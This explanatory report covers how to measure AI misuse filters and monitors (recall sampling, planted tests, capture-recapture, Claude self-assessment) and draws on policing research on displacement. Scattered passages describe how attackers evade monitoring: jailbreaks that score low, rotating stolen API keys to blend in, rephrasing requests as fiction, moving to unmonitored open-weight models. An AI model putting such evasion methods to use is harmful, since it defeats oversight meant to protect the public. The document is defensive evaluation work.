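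Regulators have reason to ask for recall. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this should mean precision and recall, because literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when violations are rare. The filter in the example makes about 9,000 mistakes in 10 million decisions (7,000 wrong flags and 2,000 misses), so its accuracy is 99.91%. A filter that never flagged anything would make only 5,000 mistakes, so its accuracy would be higher, at 99.95%.

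Some platforms already collect the data needed to count the misuse they miss. Facebook, for example, labels a sample of the content its users see and publishes the share that breaks its rules. Wei and colleagues note that multiplying this share by the total amount of content gives the number of violations, and dividing the violations removed by that number gives recall, the share of violations caught.

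### Sampling where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort if they concentrate on conversations that scored just below the filter's threshold. Suppose 90,000 of the unflagged conversations have such scores and the other 9.9 million score much lower. Reviewers read 5,000 from each band:

| Score | Conversations | Sampled | Harmful ones found | Each one found represents | Estimated misses |
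|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below threshold | 90,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 18 | 1,800 |
| Low | 9,900,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,980 | 0 |

Weighting each harmful conversation by 1 ÷ its chance of selection corrects for reading a much larger share of the first band. Estimated recall is 3,000 ÷ 4,800, or about 63%. If the low band contains no misuse, the 95% interval is narrow, at about 58% to 67%.

The narrow interval depends on that assumption. Finding nothing in 5,000 low-scoring conversations is compatible with almost 6,000 misses among the 9.9 million, which would put recall at about 28%. Finding one harmful conversation in that sample would cut the recall estimate from 63% to 44%. Weighting the sample by score doesn't bias the estimate if every conversation has a known chance of selection, but it improves precision only if most misses have fairly high scores. Missed jailbreaks may not, because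 an attack that completely evades the filter gets a low score. A developer can reduce this problem by using a different classifier's scores to choose the sample.

Wei and colleagues found in simulations that sampling by bands could estimate recall efficiently. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) refines this by also favouring the most suspicious cases within each band. The bands limit the damage if the scores are unreliable. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) adapts weighted sampling to rare categories where reviewers can label very few cases.

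### Planting known cases

A company can also plant harmful conversations in live traffic and count how many the filter flags. If it plants 200 and the filter flags 180, recall on the planted cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94%. This takes far less work than searching millions of conversations for a few misses, and it can also test how staff respond. If staff act on 120 of the 180 flags, 60% of the planted cases get a response. Reviewers mustn't be able to tell which cases are tests, or they may handle them more carefully.

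The result applies to real misuse only if the planted cases are as hard to detect as real ones. If the company's staff wrote the tests using tricks they already knew, the same filter could catch 90% of the planted cases and 60% of real misuse. Planting 2,000 similar cases would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error. Real cases that the filter missed and people found later make better tests, though they leave out misuse that nobody has found.

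Known incidents can serve the same purpose as planted cases. After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

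Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Earlier searches had already found these incidents, and all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be easier to detect than incidents that remain undiscovered.

### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture is a method that biologists use to count animals they can't see. They catch and mark some fish, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population. For misuse, two detectors take the place of the two catches, and reviewers confirm which of their flags are right:

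total harmful ≈ (harmful found by A × harmful found by B) ÷ harmful found by both.

Missed misuse can be estimated from the overlap between two detectors, without reading a random sample of unflagged traffic. Suppose filter A finds 3,000 harmful conversations and detector B finds 1,000, with 600 found by both. The estimated total is 3,000 × 1,000 ÷ 600, or 5,000, so A's estimated recall is 60%.

The calculation assumes that A is as likely to catch the conversations that B finds as the ones that B misses. Two classifiers will usually violate this assumption, because both find obvious misuse easier to catch. Suppose half of the 5,000 harmful conversations are obvious and half are disguised:

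| | Total harmful | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 2,500 | 2,250 | 900 | 810 |
| Disguised | 2,500 | 750 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 840 |

The formula now gives a total of about 3,570 instead of 5,000 and a recall of 84% instead of 60%. Applying the formula separately to the obvious and disguised cases gives the right answer, but a real company may not know how to divide them. If a developer instead builds B specifically to catch what A misses, the overlap will be small and A's recall will look too low.

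The second detector should therefore work as differently as possible from the first. A bank's fraud reports don't depend on how a scammer worded his prompt, so they are a better choice than another classifier trained on similar examples. But linking a victim's loss to a particular conversation is difficult, and misuse that neither source could detect will still be missing from the total.

### What self-assessment's 78% means

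Self-assessment, in which Anthropic has Claude review its own conversations, could be the second detector in such a comparison. It can run on a great deal of traffic because it needs little extra computation. 凤凰网 reports an increase of less than 2%, since Claude has already processed the conversation. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 describes one case in which it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

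That case proves that the other tools missed a great deal, but their recall can't be calculated from it. It also shows that a company has to decide what to count. Missing one customer can greatly lower the share of abusive conversations caught while barely changing the share of abusive accounts.

Zhang and colleagues report that recall for Claude Fable 5 is 78% overall and 94% for high-priority cases, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 94% is reassuring because reviewers should see high-priority cases first, but both recall figures are calculated using a stronger classifier's verdicts as ground truth.

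In an invented example, self-assessment could have a published figure of 78% while finding as few as 57% of harmful conversations or as many as 90%. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 900 are really harmful, and misses another 300 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000, which gives the published 78%. If those 780 include all 100 of the stronger classifier's wrong flags, and self-assessment catches none of the 300 misses, it finds 680 of the 1,200 harmful conversations, or 57%. If all 780 are harmful and it also catches all 300 misses, it finds 1,080, or 90%.

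The way Claude was trained to self-assess makes shared misses likely. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. Anthropic then trained Claude further on practice cases, scoring it partly on how close its priority ratings came to the stronger model's. Claude can therefore learn to miss the same misuse as the stronger model. If the classifier used for the comparison also misses it, those misses won't lower the 78% figure.

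There is some evidence that Claude does more than memorize its teacher's examples. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall also rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. But the increase could mean either that larger models understand misuse better or that they copy the reference model's judgments more closely.

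The false-positive rate has the same weakness. The comparison counts every conversation that only self-assessment flags as an error, but some of these will be real misuse that the reference classifier missed. Anthropic could correct both figures by having experts label random samples of four groups: conversations flagged by both models, only by self-assessment, only by the reference classifier, and by neither. The last group would need the largest sample, because misuse there is rarest.

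Another objection is that Claude is judging a conversation it took part in. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a separate classifier may understand less but is isolated from the jailbreak that persuaded the main model to help. The same jailbreak might persuade Claude that its answer was harmless. Each assessment records whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could test this by comparing recall on requests Claude refused with recall on those it answered. If recall is much lower on the answered requests, self-assessment is least reliable for the most harmful misuse. O'Shei recommends keeping independent controls alongside self-assessment.

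### When the developer can't read the conversations

All these methods except planting require someone to read users' conversations. In the smallest random sample, reviewers would read 9,998 harmless conversations to find two harmful ones. Some businesses also don't let a developer keep their data.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards runs automated checks on conversations that stay in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that attackers sometimes steal a business's login details, which is hard to detect without monitoring the business's traffic. When the system finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team but includes no prompts or replies in it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that no staff at Anthropic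 or the cloud provider can review the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use them to train classifiers.

These rules protect customers' secrets but prevent Anthropic's staff from checking a random sample for misses. The customer can check a sample itself because it holds the conversations. A single business would rarely have enough misuse for a useful estimate, but 100 businesses could each review 100 unflagged conversations and send Anthropic only the number they found harmful. The combined sample of 10,000 would give the same wide interval as in the first example. The businesses would have to apply the same definition of harm, and a business might be reluctant to report misuse by its own employees.

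Testing with planted cases doesn't require access to private conversations. A customer's security team could stage an attack from a test account and check whether it triggers a Safety Case. The team could also compare Safety Cases with alerts from its other security software, as in capture-recapture, and share only the totals.

Without such arrangements, Anthropic would have to rely on customers to tell it about errors, as ShotSpotter's vendor does. A security team might report a Safety Case that wasted its time, but it can't report an attack that neither it nor the monitor noticed.

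## Do blocked users give up or go elsewhere?

Refusing to write a scam script prevents a scam only if the scammer doesn't get the script somewhere else. Criminologists use the term displacement for cases where blocked harmful activity moves elsewhere instead of stopping. They have studied it since the 1970s, because police who crack down on one street corner may push crime to the next.

Activity can shift in several ways:

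| What changes | In street crime | In AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A dealer moves two streets away | A banned user opens a new account or tries an older model |
| Time | A burglar waits until the patrols end | An attacker waits until the company relaxes its filter |
| Method | A pickpocket turns to phone scams | A user rewrites a forbidden question as fiction |
| Target | A thief steals bicycles instead of cars | A scammer switches from investors to dating-app users |
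| Provider | A drug user finds another dealer | A user turns to another company's model |

The opposite is a diffusion of benefits, in which harm also decreases outside the area where police or a company intervened. Offenders who don't know where the patrols end may avoid neighbouring streets too.

### Crackdowns in Jersey City

Hot-spot policing concentrates patrols and other police work on a few small places with a lot of crime. Most early studies of it treated displacement as a side issue, but *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) made it the main question. Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, cracked down on one area known for street prostitution and another known for drug dealing and violence. The researchers drew two buffer zones around each area, one covering the adjacent streets and the other the streets just beyond. If crime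 simply moved around the corner, it should have risen in these zones. Extra policing there would have hidden any rise, so officers carried maps of the target areas and had to justify any arrest they made in the buffer zones.

Trained observers made more than 6,000 observations, each of one street for 20 minutes. In the first month, prostitution fell by almost 70% in the area targeted for it, and drug activity fell by 55% in the other target area. Neither seemed to move into the buffer zones. After adjustment for citywide trends, prostitution in those zones fell by 38% to 64%, depending on the zone and the period. Drug activity in the zones fell by 33% to 80%, but it had been so low that these falls weren't statistically significant.

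Interviews with people the police had arrested suggest why. Most lived near where they worked and felt comfortable there, and drug dealers said selling on someone else's turf could get them killed. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six people from the drug site (11.8%) said they had moved. Some changed their methods instead, for example by arranging dates with clients so they didn't have to wait on the street.

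The interviews probably understate movement. The researchers interviewed people arrested in the target areas, so they were less likely to reach anyone who had already left. The study also had only two sites and no comparison areas. The researchers dropped a third site, chosen for its burglaries, because police didn't carry out the plan consistently. The results therefore cover trades that depend on regular customers and territory, and they may not hold for theft.

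### Why buffer zones can miss displacement

On average, other studies have found results similar to Jersey City's. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) collected 78 tests of hot-spot policing, 62 of which reported noteworthy falls in crime. In 46 tests, researchers also looked for displacement, often by comparing buffer zones around treated places with zones around untreated ones. Overall, crime was more likely to fall than rise in the buffer zones around treated places, though the results varied by type of crime. In Newark, New Jersey, overall violence fell around the patrolled area but robbery rose. In Camden, also in New Jersey, violence, burglary and drug crime fell in the surrounding blocks, while vehicle crime seemed to move there.

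Braga and Weisburd (2020) recalculated the effect at the treated places in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* by comparing proportional changes in crime counts. They found an average reduction of 16%, about twice the 8% implied by the measure in earlier reviews. More crime would have to move elsewhere to cancel out this larger reduction, but the new figure doesn't show whether it did.

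Researchers can detect displacement in a buffer zone only if the displaced crime lands inside it and stands out from the crime already there. They have mostly used zones of one or two blocks, and a study in Peterborough, England, used 50 metres. Suppose patrols at 30 hot spots prevent 60 of the 300 crimes expected there, but all 60 move to the surrounding 6,000 streets, spread evenly at one extra crime per 100 streets. If the researchers watch only the nearest 600 streets, where they expect 180 crimes, they will see about six more, but chance alone could easily change the total by 26 in either direction.

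The researchers would correctly report that crime fell at the hot spots, since a drop of 60 there is more than chance would usually produce. They would then wrongly conclude that none of it had moved elsewhere. Watching all 6,000 streets wouldn't reliably reveal the displaced crime, because chance could change the expected total of 1,800 crimes by about 83. Only a much larger experiment could reliably detect displacement spread this thinly.

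### Property crime and violent crime in Bogotá

In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment on that scale in Bogotá, Colombia. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to extra policing, better municipal services, both or neither. For eight months, 756 streets received nearly double the usual patrol time. The city chose 201 streets for services such as street cleaning and repaired lights, and 75 of these were also among the streets with extra patrols. The researchers compared crime on streets within 250 metres of a treated street with crime on streets further away.

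Reported crimes fell by an estimated 101 on the treated streets and rose by 914 on the streets nearby. The rise near patrolled streets was only about one crime per 60 streets, but there were 52,095 such streets. The combined effects were:

| | Net change in reported crimes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
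| Homicides and sexual assaults (included in violent crime) | −60 | −176 to +56 |

All four intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't prove that crime rose. But it makes a large overall benefit unlikely. The journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

The difference between property and violent crime is somewhat better supported, since chance would produce a gap this large only about 7% of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that motive explains the difference. A thief who wants money can look for it on another street, but if a patrol keeps a man out of a drunken fight, he may have no reason to start one the next day. They cite research finding that drug trafficking in Mexico, which has a strong and lasting motive, moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased.

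There are good reasons to doubt the estimated size of the displacement. The rise in crime nearby was nine times the fall on the treated streets, which is more than patrols could cause by only moving crimes. Thieves may have committed more crimes to make up for poorer targets, but much of the rise could be chance. When the researchers changed their model to count how many treated streets were nearby, instead of whether there were any, the estimated rise disappeared. Braga and colleagues also object that treated and untreated streets were so close together that the patrols probably affected both. They add that the version of the study they reviewed confused robbery with property crime.

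Blattman and colleagues are just as sceptical of the earlier reviews. The median hot-spot study had fewer than 30 treated places, yet many reported implausibly precise estimates of spillovers. Police crackdowns clearly don't always displace crime, but whether they do on average is still uncertain. Displacement seems more likely for crimes that people commit for money.

### Moving is easier with AI

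The reasons people gave for staying put in Jersey City mostly don't apply to AI. A scammer can use a chatbot from anywhere, doesn't have to fight anyone for access, and can open an account with another company in minutes. If motive matters as it seemed to in Bogotá, fraud gangs and government hackers will usually look for another route, while someone who asks in a rage how to hurt an ex-partner may not ask again the next day.

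Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes examples of users adapting. A man running Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and he switched to a version based on anonymous sources. The refusal may still have protected the people he wanted to name.

Some attackers also had other ways to reach the same models. Propagandists rotated accounts and used foreign phone numbers. One politically motivated hacker worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. His software rotated among the keys so that his traffic blended in with their owners' traffic. Banning one account or cancelling one key does little to stop someone who has many more.

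A safeguard can be designed to move users to an older model, as with Claude Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8. This limits how much help users get, as long as the older model is much less capable of the harmful task.

Of the places blocked users can go, open-weight models are the hardest to control. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer's classifiers and monitors don't run on that copy, and there is no account to ban. An attacker refused by a closed model can switch to an open-weight one. Hugging Face's security staff made the same switch, for a legitimate purpose, after the July 2026 break-in.

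The developer of an open-weight model can still leave dangerous material out of its training data. Users can't switch off this protection the way they could switch off a filter, though someone who has the missing material could train the model on it.

How much a filter on a closed model achieves depends on how far open-weight models trail behind. If they catch up after six months, the filter can withhold the closed model's extra ability for about that long, after which a blocked user can get equally good help from an open-weight model. For tasks that open-weight models already do well, the filter mainly adds inconvenience.

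### Why the strongest models are missing from the threat report

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from fraud to weapons development. All but one of the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception was a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission), which involved the more capable Fable and Mythos classes.

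It is tempting to conclude that the safeguards on the strongest models scared attackers away. But there are several possible explanations, and the company's records could help to separate them:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Users blocked on the strongest models stop trying and don't return elsewhere |
| Displacement | The same users turn up on older models or at other companies |
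| Price | Misusers who pay their own bills avoid the strongest models, but those with stolen keys don't |
| Short exposure | Cases appear as the models stay in use for longer |
| Weaker detection | Monitors miss more planted cases on the strongest models than on older ones |

The limited availability of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could explain much of the pattern. Fable 5 came out in June, so it was available for at most three of the nine months, and access to Mythos 5 was restricted. Suppose the older models handled 20 times as much traffic as Fable 5 over the whole period and produced 20 published cases. At the same rate, Fable 5 would produce one published case on average, with a 37% chance of none.

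Price is a less convincing explanation for attackers who used stolen keys, because someone else paid. At least one group also badly wanted a stronger model. It attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased version of Claude. Every route failed, which is evidence that Anthropic controlled access to the model well. Because the group never reached the model, its attempts provide no evidence about classifiers.

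Attackers may have been displaced from one Anthropic model to another. Fable passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker could have started on Fable and been recorded as an Opus user. Anthropic could check how many of the disrupted accounts had tried Fable first.

Weaker detection is harder to rule out, because the people who seek the strongest model may also be best at disguising what they want. Anthropic could test deterrence more easily by showing warnings to a random half of flagged users, as researchers have done with people seeking abuse material.

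The published cases can't settle the question because they aren't reported as a share of any total. Anthropic chose them as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found and says they aren't typical. Comparing the models would require knowing how much traffic each one handled, how many cases of misuse the company found on each, and how many it probably missed.

The same problem affects claims about how well the safeguards work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* says the most encouraging part of the report is that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts. But a list of disrupted operations omits any the company missed, so it could look the same whether the company stopped 90% of serious misuse or 5%.

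### The net effect of a block

Displacement reduces the benefit of a filter in proportion to how many blocked users go elsewhere and how much harm they do there:

net harm averted = harm blocked × (1 − share displaced × relative harm at the new place).

The harm blocked is the harm the blocked attempts would have caused if the filter had let them through. Relative harm is the harm of a displaced attempt divided by the harm of the original, so 0.5 means half as harmful. It accounts for the quality of the help and the chance that another safeguard stops the user.

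In the earlier scam example, the filter blocked $1.8 million of losses but averted only $900,000, because half of the blocked users found equally good help elsewhere. In reality they would scatter, and some would get worse help. These invented figures show how to add up the destinations:

| What blocked users do | Share of users | Relative harm | Share × relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 40% | 0 | 0 |
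| Open a new account for the same model | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Use the company's older model | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Use a rival company's model | 20% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Run an open-weight model | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to 0.40, so the filter averts 60% of the harm it blocks, or $1.08 million. The company can observe only the users who stay on its own models. If it assumed everyone else had given up, it would subtract 0.15 instead of 0.40 and report $1.53 million.

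A filter can even increase total harm if it drives people to an unmonitored service. If 90% of the blocked users moved and each did 20% more harm than before, the net reduction in harm would be 1 − 0.9 × 1.2, or −8%, and losses would rise by $144,000.

Any diffusion of benefits has to be added to the formula's result. For example, some scammers may hear about the bans and never try, so they don't appear among the blocked attempts. In Jersey City, offenders' uncertainty about the limits of the crackdown may have helped reduce crime in the buffer zones. A company might get a similar benefit by not revealing which of its models it monitors most closely.

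The result also depends on what other companies do. Suppose the rival in the table adds a filter that stops 90% of the displaced attempts, and those users then give up. Relative harm at the rival falls from 0.75 to 0.075, and the first company's filter now averts about $1.32 million in harm, even though the filter itself has not changed.

### What shared data would add

Anthropic already shares intelligence about some of the operations it disrupts with other companies, which may help them block the same groups. Measuring displacement would require more regular sharing. Each company could send a neutral organisation coded versions of the phone numbers and payment details behind banned accounts, along with the dates of the bans. The organisation could then count how many of the banned users opened accounts elsewhere.

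A count of banned scammers who open accounts with a rival would need a comparison group, because many scammers use several models anyway. Suppose 150 of 1,000 banned scammers open an account with a rival within a month. If 90 of 1,000 similar scammers whose flags are still waiting for review do the same, the bans account for only about 60 of the 150, which puts displacement to rivals at about 6% rather than 15%.

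Pooling the data would also help detect displacement that is spread thinly across many companies. If those 60 people spread evenly over 20 companies, each would gain three, and none would notice the change in its own figures. Small buffer zones have the same problem when displacement is spread across many streets.

Matching accounts across providers would miss some blocked users who move elsewhere. Someone using a stolen API key would be identified as the key's owner, and someone running an open-weight model at home has no account. Bank records of fraud losses would include scams written with any model, so they could show whether total losses fell even when nobody can trace where the scammers went.

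## How can a filter's effect be compared with what would have happened without it?

Even with a complete record of fraud losses, a company would still have to estimate what the losses would have been without its filter to know what the filter had achieved. That estimate is often badly wrong if the company simply uses its losses from before the filter started.

### Why before-and-after counts mislead

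In March 2013, Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The list drew on a statistical model that counted people's links, through past arrests, to homicide victims. It was an early example of predictive policing, in which police use statistical models to forecast crime and act on the forecasts.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, estimated that Chicago had 3.9 fewer homicides a month once commanders had the list. They then repeated the calculation with false starting dates:

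| Assumed starting month | Estimated change in homicides per month |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | −4.2 |
| November 2012 | −4.1 |
| December 2012 | −4.5 |
| January 2013 | −4.5 |
| February 2013 | −6.3 |
| March 2013 | −5.5 |
| April 2013 (the real one) | −3.9 |
| May 2013 | −3.0 |

All six earlier dates gave a larger fall than the real date did. Homicides were already falling, and the list doesn't seem to have made them fall faster.

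Regression to the mean causes a different error. Authorities often put speed cameras where many collisions have recently occurred. Such clusters are usually partly due to bad luck, so collisions would probably fall even without a camera, as Forster (2014) explains in *Evaluating road safety schemes*. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) found some evidence of this effect in collision data from 50 mobile camera sites in and around North Yorkshire, England.

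An AI company would have the same problem if it gave a stricter filter to the customers with the most misuse. Suppose 1,000 businesses each average 10 cases of misuse a month, with only random variation. In any one month, about 83 of them will have 15 or more cases, and those 83 will average about 16. If the company gives them a stricter filter that has no effect, their average will return to 10 the next month, an apparent fall of 38%.

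Changes in recording can also distort the count. People on Chicago's list were about 50% more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the record an officer makes of an encounter. But commanders had told officers to contact people on the list, so officers may simply have filled in more cards. A better monitor can inflate a company's count of misuse in the same way.

### Finding a comparison group in Chicago

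Saunders and colleagues wanted to choose at random who went on the list, but the police refused, so the researchers compared the people on it with similar people who had been left off. Some similar people were left off because each district listed its own highest scorers and police staff had some discretion over the final choice. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list.

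Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the matched comparison group. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this result is based on only nine people on the list and five in the comparison group. Police told the researchers that they had used the list to look for suspects after shootings, so being on it may have made people more likely to be caught rather than more likely to shoot someone. An AI company could create the same bias by investigating flagged accounts more thoroughly than others, because it would then find more misuse among them.

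The list had little chance of preventing violence. Commanders received almost no guidance on how to use it, and more than two-thirds of the presentations that researchers watched at police management meetings didn't mention it. Only three of the year's 405 homicide victims were on it. Chicago later scored far more people. By 2016, more than 280,000 residents had scores high enough to attract police attention, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*.

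Matching can't remove differences that the researchers don't know about. If police staff left someone off the list because they had heard he was moving away, he would differ from the people on it in a way that no arrest record shows. With enough people or places in each group, random assignment leaves only small chance differences between the groups, including in things the researchers don't know about.

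### Six districts in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial of predictive policing in 2012. A computer model produced maps highlighting blocks with an estimated 40% or higher chance of a property crime in the next month. Three districts received these maps, and officers worked overtime in the highlighted blocks. Three similar districts also paid officers overtime to tackle property crime, but sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. The trial therefore compared the forecasts with ordinary crime maps.

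RAND, a US research organisation, found that police forecasts had no detectable effect on property crime in its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district with the forecasts and 24 without them, compared with the same seven months of the previous year. The margin of error on the difference of 16 was more than 100 crimes in either direction.

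A trial this small could easily have missed a useful effect. Its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, was between 10% and 30%, while researchers usually want at least 80%. RAND calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to reach 80% power.

The police also didn't carry out the plan consistently. Commanders never held the monthly meetings at which they were supposed to agree on tactics, and overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400. In the first four months, two of the districts with forecasts had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts. RAND points out that gaps of this size had opened up between the two groups of districts several times in the previous five years, and this one reversed in November, so it is weak evidence that the programme worked while officers put in the hours.

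Officers may not have learned much from the forecasts. RAND's researchers watched some officers look at a new map and say they already knew where the hot spots were.

### 510 days in Los Angeles

A trial in Los Angeles randomised days because there were too few districts to randomise. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) had a crime analyst and an algorithm each map small areas for officers to patrol, usually 20 per shift, in three police divisions. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received the analyst's map or the algorithm's. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds.

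The paper's main finding is a 7.4% reduction in crime with the algorithm. However, this figure doesn't come from comparing the two kinds of day. The paper's counts of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles allow that comparison:

| Division | Crimes per day with the algorithm's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 (62 days) | 5.6 (62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 (70 days) | 8.9 (82 days) |
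| Southwest | 8.4 (117 days) | 8.4 (117 days) |

(The Southwest figure for the analyst's map uses the count from a separate accuracy test, because the main count leaves out some shifts.)

Overall, there was about 1% less crime on the algorithm's days, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 6% in either direction.

The 7.4% figure is calculated from how crime varied with the time officers spent in the chosen areas. On the algorithm's days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division each week than with no patrol in those areas. On the analyst's days, the reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two reductions could also easily be due to chance.

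Nobody assigned patrol time at random, either. Officers went to the chosen areas when they weren't answering calls. On a quiet day, they would have had more time to patrol and there would have been less crime, even if the patrols had no effect.

The size of the reported effect is also hard to explain. On days when officers in Southwest were following the analyst's map, the algorithm's areas contained only 4.7% of the division's crimes. Preventing every crime there would have reduced the total by 4.7%, so a 7.4% reduction would require the patrols to deter crime elsewhere too. Mohler and colleagues think this happens, because an offender who sees an officer may avoid committing crimes for hours.

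Five of the seven authors had ties to PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing services. The paper discloses that two had founded the company and three sat on its advisory board. The other two authors worked for police forces that took part in the research. These ties are a good reason to look at the simple comparison as well as the published headline result, though they don't make the results wrong.

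More accurate predictions did not clearly reduce crime. In Southwest, the algorithm was more than twice as accurate as the analyst, whose chosen areas contained 2.1% of crimes when officers weren't using the analyst's map. But both shares were so small that doubling the share of crimes predicted could hardly change the total number of crimes.

### Comments just above and below Facebook's threshold

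Automated moderation on Facebook is much closer to an AI company's filter. In 2022, a classifier scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the users who posted them.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses a regression discontinuity design at the higher threshold to estimate the effect of deletion. Comments that score just above and just below the threshold should be nearly identical, and so should the people who wrote them. If the two groups of people behave differently afterwards, deletion is the likely reason.

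The threshold didn't settle every case. Facebook deleted some comments below it, for example after users reported them, and left up some above it. The researchers allowed for this with the formula

effect of a deletion = jump in later rule-breaking at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted.

For example, suppose Facebook deleted 20% of comments just below the threshold and 80% of those just above it, and later violations per user averaged 0.23 just below the threshold and 0.17 just above it. Dividing the 0.06 drop in violations by the 0.60 difference in deletion rates would give an effect of 0.10 fewer violations for each deletion.

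The study covered 412 million comments by adult US users over three months. Its main results were:

| | Average just below the threshold | Estimated effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders: violations in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| First-time offenders: posts and comments in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Threads of up to 20 comments: later violations | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Threads of up to 20 comments: later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |

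Deleting a user's comment roughly halved that user's violations over the following week. The user also posted less, which would explain part of the fall. But after 28 days, the estimated effect on posting had shrunk and was no longer significant, while the effect on violations remained. Deletion also reduced violations by other people in short threads, but had no clear effect in longer ones. Hiding a comment had no clear effect anywhere.

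The results apply only to borderline comments. Someone who posts an unmistakable threat may respond differently to a deletion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also note that Facebook had already hidden most comments just below the deletion threshold, so they compared deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing, and the full effect of deletion could be larger.

A more serious problem is that the study measured violations by how often Facebook hid or deleted a user's comments. A user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed, or who continued from another account, would appear to have reformed. One of the three authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which is probably the only way to get such data.

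### Random warnings on a decoy website

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial without exposing anyone to real harm. They built a men's fitness website and placed an advertisement on it for a fake pornography site, which offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Of roughly 29,000 visitors, 528 clicked on the advertisement.

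The researchers randomly divided these 528 people into three groups. One group went straight to the fake site's front page. The others first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, either as plain text or with a short animation of a man being arrested. Anyone who tried to enter the site got a message that it was down for maintenance. Without a warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who saw the text warning and 38% of those who saw the warning with the animation.

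In an earlier trial by the same team, the fake site advertised "barely legal" pornography, and warnings reduced the share of people who tried to enter from 73% to 50%. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews crime prevention research, rates such warnings as effective.

These trials are good evidence that a warning changes what people do in the next few seconds. They don't show whether the people who turned back went to a real site later. The researchers also couldn't tell whether someone who clicked "enter" would have uploaded a picture, or whether the picture would have been illegal.

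### How an AI company could run a study

An AI company could use four designs:

| Design | What the company does | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Switches on a new filter for a random half of users | The filter's average effect across all users |
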